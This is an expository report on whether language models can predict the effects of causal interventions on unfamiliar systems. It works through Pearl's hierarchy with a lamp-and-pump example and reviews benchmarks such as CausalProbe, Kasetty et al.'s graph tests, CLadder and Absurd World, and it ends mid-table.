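# Whether language models can predict the effects of interventions on unfamiliar systems

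## What it means to predict an intervention

An intervention is an action that sets, changes or removes one part of a system from outside, such as a doctor giving a drug, an engineer closing a valve or a biologist disabling a gene. Predicting an intervention means saying how the rest of the system will respond before anyone has tried it. Much of experimental science exists because such predictions are hard to make from observation alone. Large language models often predict interventions on familiar systems well, but a correct answer about aspirin, for example, may come directly from a model's training data. It is harder to establish whether a model can predict what an action will do in a system it has never encountered, and how it goes wrong when it can't.

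A large language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it picks the token that means stop. Pietsch's *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes training as a form of blinding, in which the procedure hides a token in a real text, compares the network's probabilities with the hidden token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After training on billions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that reward success.

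The blinding procedure rewards knowing which words follow which, without reference to actions or their effects, and that looks like the knowledge one gets from watching. But people write about what they did and what happened as a result, in lab reports, recipes and repair manuals, and a network that predicts such text well has to learn some of this. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most of this field uses, argued in 2018 that machine learning had not got past observation. By 2023 he had changed his mind about text, telling Mackenzie in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) that it can itself contain information about interventions. He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not carry an answer over to a new problem with the same structure. Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, adds that causal words are visible in text even though causal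 facts may be invisible in data, so a pure text predictor could learn the right answers without grasping what an action is. Pietsch is more optimistic. He argues that training resembles experiment, because the network is trained on enormous numbers of word sequences in varied contexts and learns which differences affect what follows. That may well be right about structure in text. But what the network learns this way applies to the world only as far as the texts describe the world correctly, and it helps least with a system nobody has written about. For such a system, the argument of *Causal Parrots* (2023), that models repeat causal facts from their training data, is strongest.

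### A lamp, a pump and three kinds of question

In this example, a machine has a lamp and a pressure gauge on the front and a hidden pump inside. The pump is on half the time. When it is on, the lamp is lit 90% of the time and the pressure is high 80% of the time. When it is off, those figures are 10% and 20%. The lamp does not affect the pressure.

A structural causal model turns a description like this into a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables the model explains, one function for each of those, and a probability distribution over the background. For the machine, the background is a coin toss and two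 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, here a and b. The equations are then:

- pump: on if the coin lands heads
- lamp: lit if a is below 0.9 (pump on) or below 0.1 (pump off)
- pressure: high if b is below 0.8 (pump on) or below 0.2 (pump off)

A causal graph shows only which variables directly affect which others, with an arrow for each direct effect. Here one arrow runs from pump to lamp and another from pump to pressure, with none between lamp and pressure. The pump is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

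Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels: observing, intervening, and imagining what would have happened. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates them in turn with the questions of what a survey tells us about an election result, what happens if a shop doubles a price, and whether aspirin stopped a headache. Old sales data alone are not enough to answer the shop's question, since customers may behave differently once the price has changed.

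Start with observing. Out of 100 days, the pump is on for 50 and off for 50. The lamp is lit on 45 of the days with the pump on and 5 of the days with it off, so on 50 days in all, and on 90% of those the pump is running. Pressure is high on 36 of the 45 days and on 1 of the 5. That makes 37 days out of 50, or 74%:

P(high | lamp lit) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now someone switches the lamp on by hand. Pearl's notation for this is do(lamp = lit), and the do-operator is a precise instruction: strike out the lamp's equation, write "lamp = lit" in its place, and leave every other equation alone. On the graph, the arrow from pump to lamp disappears. If a hand lights the lamp on all 100 days, the pump still runs on 50 of them, with high pressure on 40, and stands idle on 50, with high pressure on 10:

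P(high | do(lamp = lit)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The two sums differ only in their weights. Seeing the lamp light by itself raises the probability that the pump is running from 50% to 90%, but switching the lamp on by hand leaves it at 50%. Similarly, the chance of high pressure is 26% when someone merely sees that the lamp is dark, but 50% when they turned it off themselves. An observer would therefore find high pressure more often on lit days than on dark days, by 48 percentage points, even though the lamp has no effect on pressure.

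Removing the lamp means deleting its equation and its variable. No other equation takes the lamp as an input, so pressure is still high on half of all days, but without the lamp the operator can guess the pressure no better than chance. Removing the pump is harder because both remaining equations need a value for it. If a missing pump behaves like an idle one, pressure is high on only 20% of days and the lamp is lit on 10%. If the chamber leaks without the pump, those figures will be different, and the description above does not give enough information to calculate them. Predicting the effect of removing a variable can therefore require more knowledge than predicting the effect of setting it to a value.

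(The do-operator in this form is what Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call a hard intervention, which forces a variable to a value. A soft one changes how the variable responds to its causes, as when an electrician rewires the lamp so that it lights on only 60% of the days when the pump runs.)

Imagining means working out what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different. Suppose that today the lamp was lit and the pressure was high. If someone had kept the lamp dark, the pressure would certainly still have been high, because we keep the coin and both random numbers at today's values and the lamp does not appear in the pressure equation. The three questions sound similar in English, but their answers for this machine are 74%, 50% and 100%.

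### Why watching does not settle what doing will bring

The 50% came from knowing the equations. With only a logbook of lamp and pressure readings, at least three different machines would fit the data perfectly: the one with the hidden pump, one where the lamp lights at random and raises the pressure, and one where high pressure tends to turn the lamp on.

| Machine | High pressure, on seeing the lamp lit | High pressure, after do(lamp = lit) | Lamp lit, after do(pressure = high) |
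|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pump drives both | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| Lamp raises pressure | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| Pressure lights the lamp | 74% | 50% | 74% |

Logging more days would not help, since all three machines would produce the same log forever. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normal. For any structural causal model, there is another that matches all its observations but gives a different result for some intervention. Their broader result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, also covers imagining, the level above intervention. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level determines everything on the level above it is zero.

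The machine with the pump illustrates that step. On days when the pump was on and the pressure was high, we can ask whether the pressure would also have been high with the pump off. Under the equations above, it would have been on a quarter of those days, the ones where b fell below 0.2. If we change one rule, so that with the pump off the pressure is high when b is *above* 0.8, that share drops from 25% to zero. Every experiment on the machine still gives the same result, with high pressure 80% of the time when the pump is on and 20% when it is off.

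Observational data can still support causal conclusions, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, but only in combination with something besides the data. A person who knows the graph and has a log of the pump can compute the 50% without touching the machine, by averaging the pressure rate across the pump's states, weighted by how often each state occurs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that correct causal assumptions do not guarantee correct predictions about interventions if the observed frequencies are wrong. Someone who knows that the pump drives both dials but is badly mistaken about how often it runs can still get the wrong answer.

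The lamp is a mild case because the mistake only suggests an effect that doesn't exist. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, it makes a harmful drug look helpful. Physicians prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that happens to indicate natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were.

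Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built systems with this kind of trap to test small language models, which he trained from scratch to answer do-questions with four records from the system in view each time. The models had 25.7 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model has. A hidden confounder made two variables move in opposite directions although one in fact raised the other. When the records were plain observations, the model got the direction of the effect backwards in 29 of 50 test systems and right in only 7, and its answers for the rest were too flat to call. When the records showed interventions on the variable in question, a model trained the same way got 41 of 50 right. With two records of each type, the model was right in 18 systems and backwards in 19. When Xun deleted the observations at test time, without any retraining, it got 7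 of 9 systems right, so it could use the interventional records, but the correlations in the observations had overridden them. These are toy models with a vocabulary of 41 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems, though a version with about a billion adjustable numbers showed a weaker form of the same tendency.

The same mistake can occur when the action is the model's own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and a model trained on recordings of an expert who always knew where the prize was. In the recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then chooses a box at random, it will predict the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize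 is. The paper proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions.

Skill at forecasting, then, does not necessarily bring skill at predicting interventions, and there is recent evidence that it does not reliably do so in large models. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on saved positions from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The researchers edited a position, ran the game with and without the edit, and asked each model to predict the difference. Most models predicted the direction of change better than chance. For the size of the change, perfect forecasts score 1 and always predicting no effect scores 0. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, even with the whole game in view. The models also changed their forecasts as much for placebo edits, which have almost no effect, as for real ones, so they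 made the same mistake as in the lamp example, responding to the fact that something had been changed.

A correct prediction can also come from a wrong model of the system. In the table, someone who wrongly thinks that pressure lights the lamp still gives the right answer, 50%, about switching the lamp on by hand. The mistake shows only in the answer to a further question, here the one about forcing the pressure up. Mechanism recovery means finding the system's actual graph and equations, not just getting one outcome right. A world model is a representation that predicts how a system responds to actions. It may be in the network, or in notes or code that the language model writes for itself. It is an internal causal model if the network's own computation encodes it and the predictions depend on it. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose decisions stay near the best possible under a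 large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their proof requires a very large range, though, and covers only decisions that do not themselves alter the environment. The theorem therefore at most suggests that a language model that has passed a few dozen test questions has learned such a model.

### Three senses of "unseen"

A system is unseen if the model's training data does not include its behaviour under the intervention in question. Researchers use "unseen" for at least three situations, some much harder to predict than others.

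A system may be unfamiliar only because its parts have been renamed. If the pump is called a dorv, the lamp a sile and the pump's pressure its quan, no existing text would describe what happens to the quan when someone lights the sile. But the structure, one hidden cause with two effects, is standard in textbooks on causal inference. A model passes if it recognises that structure without the familiar names.

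A system may also be new but fully described. For example, the prompt might give eleven variables and an equation for each, in an arrangement nobody has used before. To predict an intervention's effect, the model has to apply the do-operator correctly to these equations and keep track of the consequences.

The hardest situation is a system whose rules the model must discover. The model sees a panel of switches and dials, perhaps with some old readings, and has to work out what to try. This usually takes a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. There is some reason to think that training on text can prepare a model for this. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent purely to imitate an expert who first intervened on each of five variables and then used the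 results to reach a goal. Given systems with a causal link that had never occurred in its training, the agent experimented, found the link and did almost as well as possible, though it could not do this by observation alone at test time. The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla could also generalise such strategies from a prompt with worked examples and explanations.

Among the cases that follow, published causal facts are not unseen, so they serve as a baseline. The small systems described in a prompt test renaming and full description. Software tests full description if the model can read the code, and discovery if it can only run it. Simulated laboratories and new games also test discovery. Gene knockouts and unpublished experiments fit these categories less neatly. Their results are new and nobody knows the full rules, but there is a large related literature, so a model may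 do well by informed analogy. The studies of the network's internals and of questions that have no answer apply to all of these cases.

In this report, "intervention" always means do(X = x) or a removal, carried out on a specific system. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for an action introduced into a written situation whose likely outcome the model must name. Common sense is often enough to predict that outcome.

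### A wrong answer that sounds right

Suppose someone asks a model how likely high pressure is after the lamp is switched on by hand. The model answers 74% and explains that the lamp warms the chamber, so the gas inside expands and the pressure rises. That figure is the correct answer to a different question, and the explanation, though plausible physics, doesn't describe this machine. This is a confident hallucination, a false answer stated as fact when the model lacks the knowledge to support it. Zhao and colleagues use "causal hallucination" more narrowly, for the tendency to infer causes where there are none. The lamp answer is an example of both, but a model can also be confidently wrong when it denies an effect that exists.

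An answer of 74% does not by itself identify the error. A model with the right graph would also answer 74% if it assumed that the pump runs 90% of the time instead of 50%, because the calculation is the same. Asking about do(lamp = dark) distinguishes the two errors. A model that has confused seeing with doing will answer 26%, while one with the wrong figure for the pump will answer 74% again.

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 74% of the things it calls 74% likely should happen. The model's 74% is well calibrated for someone who only watches the machine, but it is 24 points too high for someone who flips the switch. Good calibration on forecasts therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on interventions. If the prompt had contained only the logbook and hadn't mentioned a pump, no single figure would have been justified. The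 model should then abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying what information is missing (here, what happens when somebody flips the switch), even though guessing has a better expected score on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

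## Known causal facts and the argument that models only repeat them

The result that first raised hopes came from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a test that statisticians had built for another purpose. Each pair consists of measurements of two variables that vary together, such as altitude and temperature, where people already know which one causes the other. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) presented 100 pairs from 37 data sets. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) uses a later version with 108 pairs, including age and hourly wage.

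A statistical method must identify the cause from two columns of numbers. Correlation isn't enough, as the lamp and the pump showed, so the method needs an extra assumption. A common one is that the other influences on the effect (wind and sunshine, for temperature) are unrelated to the cause. If the numbers fit that assumption in only one direction, the method selects that direction. The best method in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) scored 82% on 99 of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

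In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models only the names of the two variables in each pair, without the numerical data. The models identified the cause in up to 96% of the pairs.

A correct answer here implies a correct prediction about an intervention. If altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, then carrying a thermometer up a mountain will lower its reading, and heating a village will not change its altitude. But both facts were in print long before anyone trained a language model, so the system is not unfamiliar. The two scores also measure different skills. The statistical method used the measurements and would have done equally well with unnamed columns, whereas the GPT models had only the names. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that names can be enough because scientific writing contains many statements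 about what happens when someone clamps or removes a variable, and most of them are true because their writers understood the systems.

Some of the pairs are odd tests of causal knowledge. In pair 85, the variables are the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, and it is hard to say what setting the week to 10 would mean as an intervention. *Causal Parrots* concludes from such examples that high scores on the collection are meaningless. That seems too strong, since a model that gets the pair right has learned something about time and milk.

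### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* builds a general argument on this kind of success. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Observations alone do not determine what an intervention will do. This is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem from the previous section.
2. Text is an unusual kind of observation, because some of the things it records are causal facts. "Smoking causes cancer" is a string of words like any other, and it also answers a question about an intervention.
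3. A network that learns which words go together can therefore learn to complete causal questions with causal facts, by correlation alone.
4. So when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. It has no causal model of smoking or cancer.

The paper makes the second step precise with a "meta SCM", a second structural causal model whose ordinary observations contain answers to interventional questions about the first. Its example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, which probably exists because wealth raises both. In the simplified version, a coin flip determines whether a country is rich. Separate flips determine whether a rich country eats a lot of chocolate and whether it has many laureates, while a poor country eats little chocolate and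 has few laureates. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. If every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would still be a quarter. The meta SCM's only variable is the causal graph itself, which has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to laureates but none between chocolate and laureates. A reader who has that graph and the overall share can correctly predict the result of this intervention without seeing an experiment.

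The first three steps seem right to methodologists on both sides, but they show only that a model *could* answer correctly by repetition. The conclusion depends on the word "only" in the fourth step, and the paper offers that step as a conjecture. Proving it would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that models really give those answers. The paper regards the first two tasks as close to infeasible and tests the third, but a language model with a good causal model of chocolate and wealth would also pass that test.

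The chocolate example requires a small causal inference as well as repetition. The graph does not contain the answer, one quarter. To get it, the reader has to notice that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, conclude that making people eat chocolate would not affect laureates, and then look up the overall share. If a language model can do this, the argument's fourth step is false, even though every fact the model used came from text.

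In the experiments, looking up stored facts worked about as well as asking GPT-3 directly on six small causal graphs. The team built a lookup program from 16,567 cause-effect pairs in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. The program answered each question by finding the stored sentence closest to it in meaning. For the question of whether driving style affects remaining fuel, it found "driving causes lack of fuel" and gave the right answer for four of five phrasings. GPT-3 often behaved like a lookup program too, and could give a noticeably different graph when the team reworded the question. It also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but got this right when the prompt mentioned that "most people" say the metal is heavier.

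GPT-4's results fit the conjecture less well. On 20 questions of the type "A causes B and B causes C, so does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 100%. Answering yes every time would have scored 75%. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the paper, including the questions, but calls this speculation. The worry is reasonable, but it also exposes a weakness in the conjecture. Wrong answers can be explained as poor repetition and right answers as repetition of facts seen in training, so no score can count against the conjecture as long as nobody can search the training data.

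One of the six graphs, Earthquake, comes from a textbook example in which two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone when a burglar alarm goes off. When the team asked GPT-4 about the graph's arrows one at a time, it often replied that it knew nothing about John or Mary and so couldn't say whether they would call. Abstaining was sensible given the question, but the team left these replies unscored because a model could otherwise avoid every difficult arrow by saying it didn't know.

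### Text also reports experiments

The argument that models only repeat known causal facts assumes that text is a record of observations that happens to include some causal facts. Lampinen and colleagues object that text also records interventions and their outcomes, and that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

Their evidence includes the agent described earlier, which found and used a causal link that had never occurred in its training. The team compared its choices with those of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or following the correlations. The agent's choices were closer to the best possible choices than to those of any shortcut.

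The test of Chinchilla used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule made one of these properties determine which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked episodes, in which an experimenter made an object unique in one property and then checked whether picking it up earned the reward. In those episodes, the reward depended on only two of the three properties. Chinchilla then had to discover that it now depended on the third, and it succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

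These results refute the idea that a model trained passively can only repeat facts. They don't show that ordinary web text is enough, since the agent's training data was all clean experiments by an expert who never made a mistake. The agent had also learned how to find things out by experimenting, and could not have predicted what an intervention would do before it experimented. The reply is therefore more convincing for tests in which a model can experiment than for tests in which it must predict the outcome of an intervention in advance.

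Pearl's later remarks are somewhere in between. In his interview with Mackenzie, he compared a language model's situation to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from books. ChatGPT eventually gave what he called an A+ answer to his question about a firing squad, in which the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had held his fire. But he thought that even a machine that learns by acting would need a causal model to infer the result of an untried action from the results of those it has tried, or to infer the result of doing both A and B from the results of doing each separately. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu argue that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that the theory of structural causal models is still valuable.

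Pietsch describes how training on text could favour real causes over mere correlates. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", changing "German" to "French" changes the last word, but changing "word" to "token" does not. A network that does not reflect this difference will make more errors, so training gradually corrects it. Pietsch applies the same reasoning to wet streets. If raincoats accompany wet streets 95% of the time and rain always does, a network that relies on raincoats will sometimes be wrong, and training should shift it towards using rain instead.

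This works only if the text mentions the rain. If it mentions only raincoats and streets, raincoats are the best predictor available and training will preserve them, although handing them out would not make the street wet. The hidden pump was a missing cause, like the rain here. Pietsch also shows that the usual training error is lowest when the probability a network gives to a word equals that word's share in the training text. If 90% of the texts that begin a certain sentence end it with the same wrong cause, a network that has learned this perfectly will give that cause a probability of 90%. This probability matches how often people wrote the claim, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

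Even when the training data includes experiments, a model may not use them to predict the direction of an effect. Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100% in six steps, while the test prompts contained plain observations. The model did not get better at predicting the direction, which it got right in 50% of systems at the start, mostly by luck, and 40% at the end. The size of the predicted effect more than doubled, so the model had learned something from the interventions, but it still took the direction from the correlations in the prompt. When prompts also contained interventional records, a single observation did little harm, but four were enough to dominate the prediction. If large commercial models had the same weakness, including old sales figures in a prompt could worsen a prediction about a price change.

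### Questions from after the training cut-off

A more direct test for repetition is to ask about events that nobody had written about when training ended. For *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Li and colleagues built a question set called CausalProbe 2024 from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January 1 and April 29, 2024. None of the four models they tested had training data from after August 2023. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and results, each with a short background passage. The easy and hard versions have 3,461 questions each, and the hard version includes made-up cause-effect pairs among the wrong answers.

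The percentages below are for models that answered without special prompting. COPA and e-CARE are older tests of everyday causal knowledge, and ChatGPT wrote the material for CausalNet.

| Test | Source material | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75 | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68 | 78 | 81 | 86 |
| CausalNet | ChatGPT | 67 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
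| CausalProbe, easy | news from 2024 | 62 | 72 | 73 | 76 |
| CausalProbe, hard | news from 2024 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 69 |

Chi and colleagues interpret the drop using two levels of reasoning, which are not Pearl's levels. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge from the network or the prompt, and level 2 is deducing new causal knowledge. They conclude that the models can do only level 1.

The scores don't justify that much. The easy and hard versions use the same articles, yet Claude 3 Opus scores 7 points lower on the hard one, so scores depend on how the wrong answers are written as well as on the date. Three of the four models do better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, even though CausalNet is newer. A further check measured how predictable each test's wording was to the two Llama models. CausalProbe was the more predictable, which by the method's logic suggests it was more familiar, though text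 with a background passage may simply be easier to predict. The publication dates are better evidence that the questions were new.

Bad questions explain little of the drop. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree averaged 87% on samples of 20 hard questions, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 73% even on the questions that at least two of three volunteers had answered correctly. The models were fairly cautious. On a third version of the test, with one to four correct options per question, GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided every false option about 75% of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 85%, though they often missed some of the true ones. The test did not measure the models' confidence. Its questions were about causes and results in news stories, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can predict the effects of an intervention. All four models are also now old.

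Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of memorisation in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. One of them, Amit Sharma, also co-wrote the paper with the 96% result. They examined causal graphs from BNLearn, a public collection that researchers have used for decades. The model listed every variable in three of the six graphs they tried when given only the graph's name. Nobody can infer a list of variables from a name like "Alarm", so the model must have recalled them. When it was also given the variables, it reproduced every arrow in three small graphs, including Earthquake, the one with John and Mary. A model may therefore decline to answer a question about John's phone calls but still be able to give the textbook's answer when the prompt names the example.

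The team then collected four graphs that experts had drawn up after the training cut-off. Success is measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's arrows that are right with the share of the true arrows that it finds. A perfect graph scores 1. On Asia, a well-known BNLearn graph about lung disease, a method that asks the model to work outwards from each variable scored 0.93. The new graphs were much harder:

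| New graph | Variables | Language model alone | Best method using data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The combined method keeps the links that the language model proposes and uses a statistical algorithm to determine the rest. It usually does best, which suggests that the model contributes something useful even when it can't have memorised the graph, presumably because a new graph contains many familiar relationships. Part of the gap between the Alzheimer's graph and Asia may also come from how the Alzheimer's graph was built. It includes every arrow that at least two of five experts chose, and the experts disagreed a good deal.

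The form of the question strongly affected how often the model's causal claims were false. When the researchers asked about every possible pair of variables in the Alzheimer's graph, only 17% of the arrows the model asserted were right, compared with 69% when they used the method that works outwards from each variable. So a model that knows many true causal facts can still produce many false ones if someone asks it about enough pairs.

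GPT-4 Turbo, whose training ended after the four graphs had appeared, did better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the one about COVID-19 in the lungs. A fact that is online in only a few places may therefore be nearly as hard for a model as one that is not online at all. Low scores on such graphs could come from missing knowledge or from poor reasoning. To separate the two, researchers need questions that state all the necessary facts and give the variables invented names.

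## Small systems described in the prompt

Suppose a prompt states that b causes k, that k causes t, and that there are no other causal links. If someone then sets k to a fixed value, b no longer affects t. The prompt contains everything needed to work this out, so missing facts can't explain a wrong answer. A model also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody has written about b, k and t before.

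*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on three causal graphs. In the first, A affects B. In the second, A is a confounder that affects both B and C. In the third, A affects B and B affects C. The prompt lists every arrow, states that the list is complete, and describes a perfect (or "hard") intervention on one variable. The model then answers yes or no to whether one variable causes a change in another.

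### One item by hand

In the chain from b to k to t, b affects k directly and t indirectly, and k affects t. Intervening on k deletes the arrow from b to k but leaves the arrow from k to t in place. The first arrow is deleted because whoever intervenes now sets k, so b no longer affects it.

| Question | Original chain | After the intervention on k |
|---|---|---|
| Does b affect k? | yes | no |
| Does b affect t? | yes | no |
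| Does k affect t? | yes | yes |

An intervention on b would change none of these answers, since no arrow leads into b.

The test is about which answers change. Let C be 1 if a path of arrows runs from the first variable to the second, and 0 if not. The correct result for each question is then

C(original graph) − C(graph after the intervention)

which is 1 − 0 = 1 for b and t, and 1 − 1 = 0 for k and t. Scoring only this difference would be too generous. A model that wrongly believed k never affected t would get 0 − 0 = 0 on the last question, which matches the correct result by accident. The researchers therefore asked about the original graph in a separate prompt and gave a point only if the model got both that answer and the difference right. In effect, both yes-or-no answers have to be correct, so tossing a coin for each would earn 25%.

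A more useful comparison is a reader who understands the graph perfectly but ignores the intervention. That reader would get only one of the three questions above right, but would average 69% across all eight combinations of graph and intervened variable.

### Letters, known pairs and shuffled words

The researchers named the variables in three ways. Some prompts used random letters. Others used cause-effect pairs from the Tübingen collection, such as altitude and temperature, which models may have memorised. The rest used shuffled words from the same collection, so a prompt might state that altitude causes horsepower. The researchers ran each combination with fifteen sets of names. The percentages below are averages over the eight combinations.

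| Model | Random letters | Known pairs | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 34 | 44 |
| Reader who ignores the intervention | 69 | 69 | 69 |

These results are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all six. The three GPT-4 models were already close to perfect on many items. When the variables were named with letters, GPT-4 made no mistakes on the two-variable graph or the confounder graph. The other three models scored lower on average than someone would by ignoring the intervention.

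Llama 2 read the original confounder graph correctly only 59% of the time, so it often failed before it had to consider the intervention. Llama 3.1 read the original graphs almost perfectly, so most of its mistakes must concern the intervention. When someone intervenes on the first variable of a chain, every answer stays "yes". Llama 3.1 scored 38% on these cases, so it usually reported that an effect had vanished when it hadn't. GPT-4 made the same mistake in about a fifth of them. The wording may partly explain these mistakes, because a variable held at a fixed value isn't changing, and a reader could reasonably say that it doesn't "cause a change" in anything.

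Memorised facts don't seem to explain why real words were harder than letters. If they did, known pairs should be the hardest, because a model that has learned that altitude affects temperature might keep saying so after an intervention has cut the link. But on the two-variable graph, when the intervention cut the only arrow, GPT-4o was right about that arrow 15 times out of 15 with letters, 14 with known pairs and 11 with shuffled words.

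Kasetty and colleagues report that models did worse with shuffled words but don't test why. A likely reason is that, to answer correctly, the model has to accept something that sounds false, such as that age changes temperature in the system described. Letters avoid this problem. The three-variable prompts with known pairs did not, because the researchers filled the third place with a random word, which produced statements such as "age causes altitude". That could explain why GPT-4-turbo's score fell about as much with known pairs as with shuffled words. The evidence is thin, however, because each comparison rests on a few answers, and GPT-4's score barely fell.

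GPT-4o's success also depended partly on familiar vocabulary. In another version, the prompt defined an operation with a made-up name that did exactly what an intervention does, and then used only that name. GPT-4o's score fell from 96% to 78%, while GPT-4-turbo still scored 98%.

The researchers tested no people. They also required a plain yes or no, with up to ten retries, so the results don't show how certain the models were.

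### Questions with numbers

CLadder, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that include probabilities. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a causal engine computes each answer from a graph, and templates turn the problem into English. Some versions replace ordinary nouns with nonsense words. Jin and colleagues found that this barely changed models' scores, which suggested that the models weren't relying on memorised facts.

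Early models did little better than chance on these questions, while recent reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, regularly exceed 90%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) argues that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and found that many could be answered by comparing two numbers. A typical question gives the chance of X with and without Y, and asks whether do(Y) would make X more likely. Comparing the two chances almost always gives the right answer.

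The same trick would give the wrong answer for the lamp and the pump. If the comparison nearly always works in CLadder, cases like this must be rare there.

A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy across all question types using only superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues also trained four small language models on CLadder questions. Their accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and all four passed 94% after 16,000 examples. Commercial models may have been trained on similar questions, since copies of CLadder are widely available online. Separately, the team deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, without which the questions have no strict answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

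The team favors the explanation that models have learned the generator's patterns, but the deletion test doesn't quite prove it. A model without the graph may reasonably assume that there is no confounder, which usually leads to the right answer in CLadder. The same model might still use the graph when it has one. However, CLadder can't settle whether models use the graph or rely on learned patterns, because a random forest can nearly pass it.

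### When the rules contradict experience

A stricter test of whether a model follows a description is to change the rules of a familiar system. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty shootout in which two teams take five shots each, every hit earns a point, and the team with more points wins. It then replaces one or more rules. In one version misses earn the points, in another the lowest score wins, and in a third the players shoot the net at the ball. Changing how shots affect the score is closer to a soft intervention than to do(X = x). The prompt states the new rules in full and gives a commentary on the game, and the model has to name the winner.

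Each of fourteen models judged 100 games under each set of rules. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Normal rules | Misses score | Lowest score wins | Misses score, net shot at ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94 | 89 | 94 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81 | 48 | 78 | 55 |

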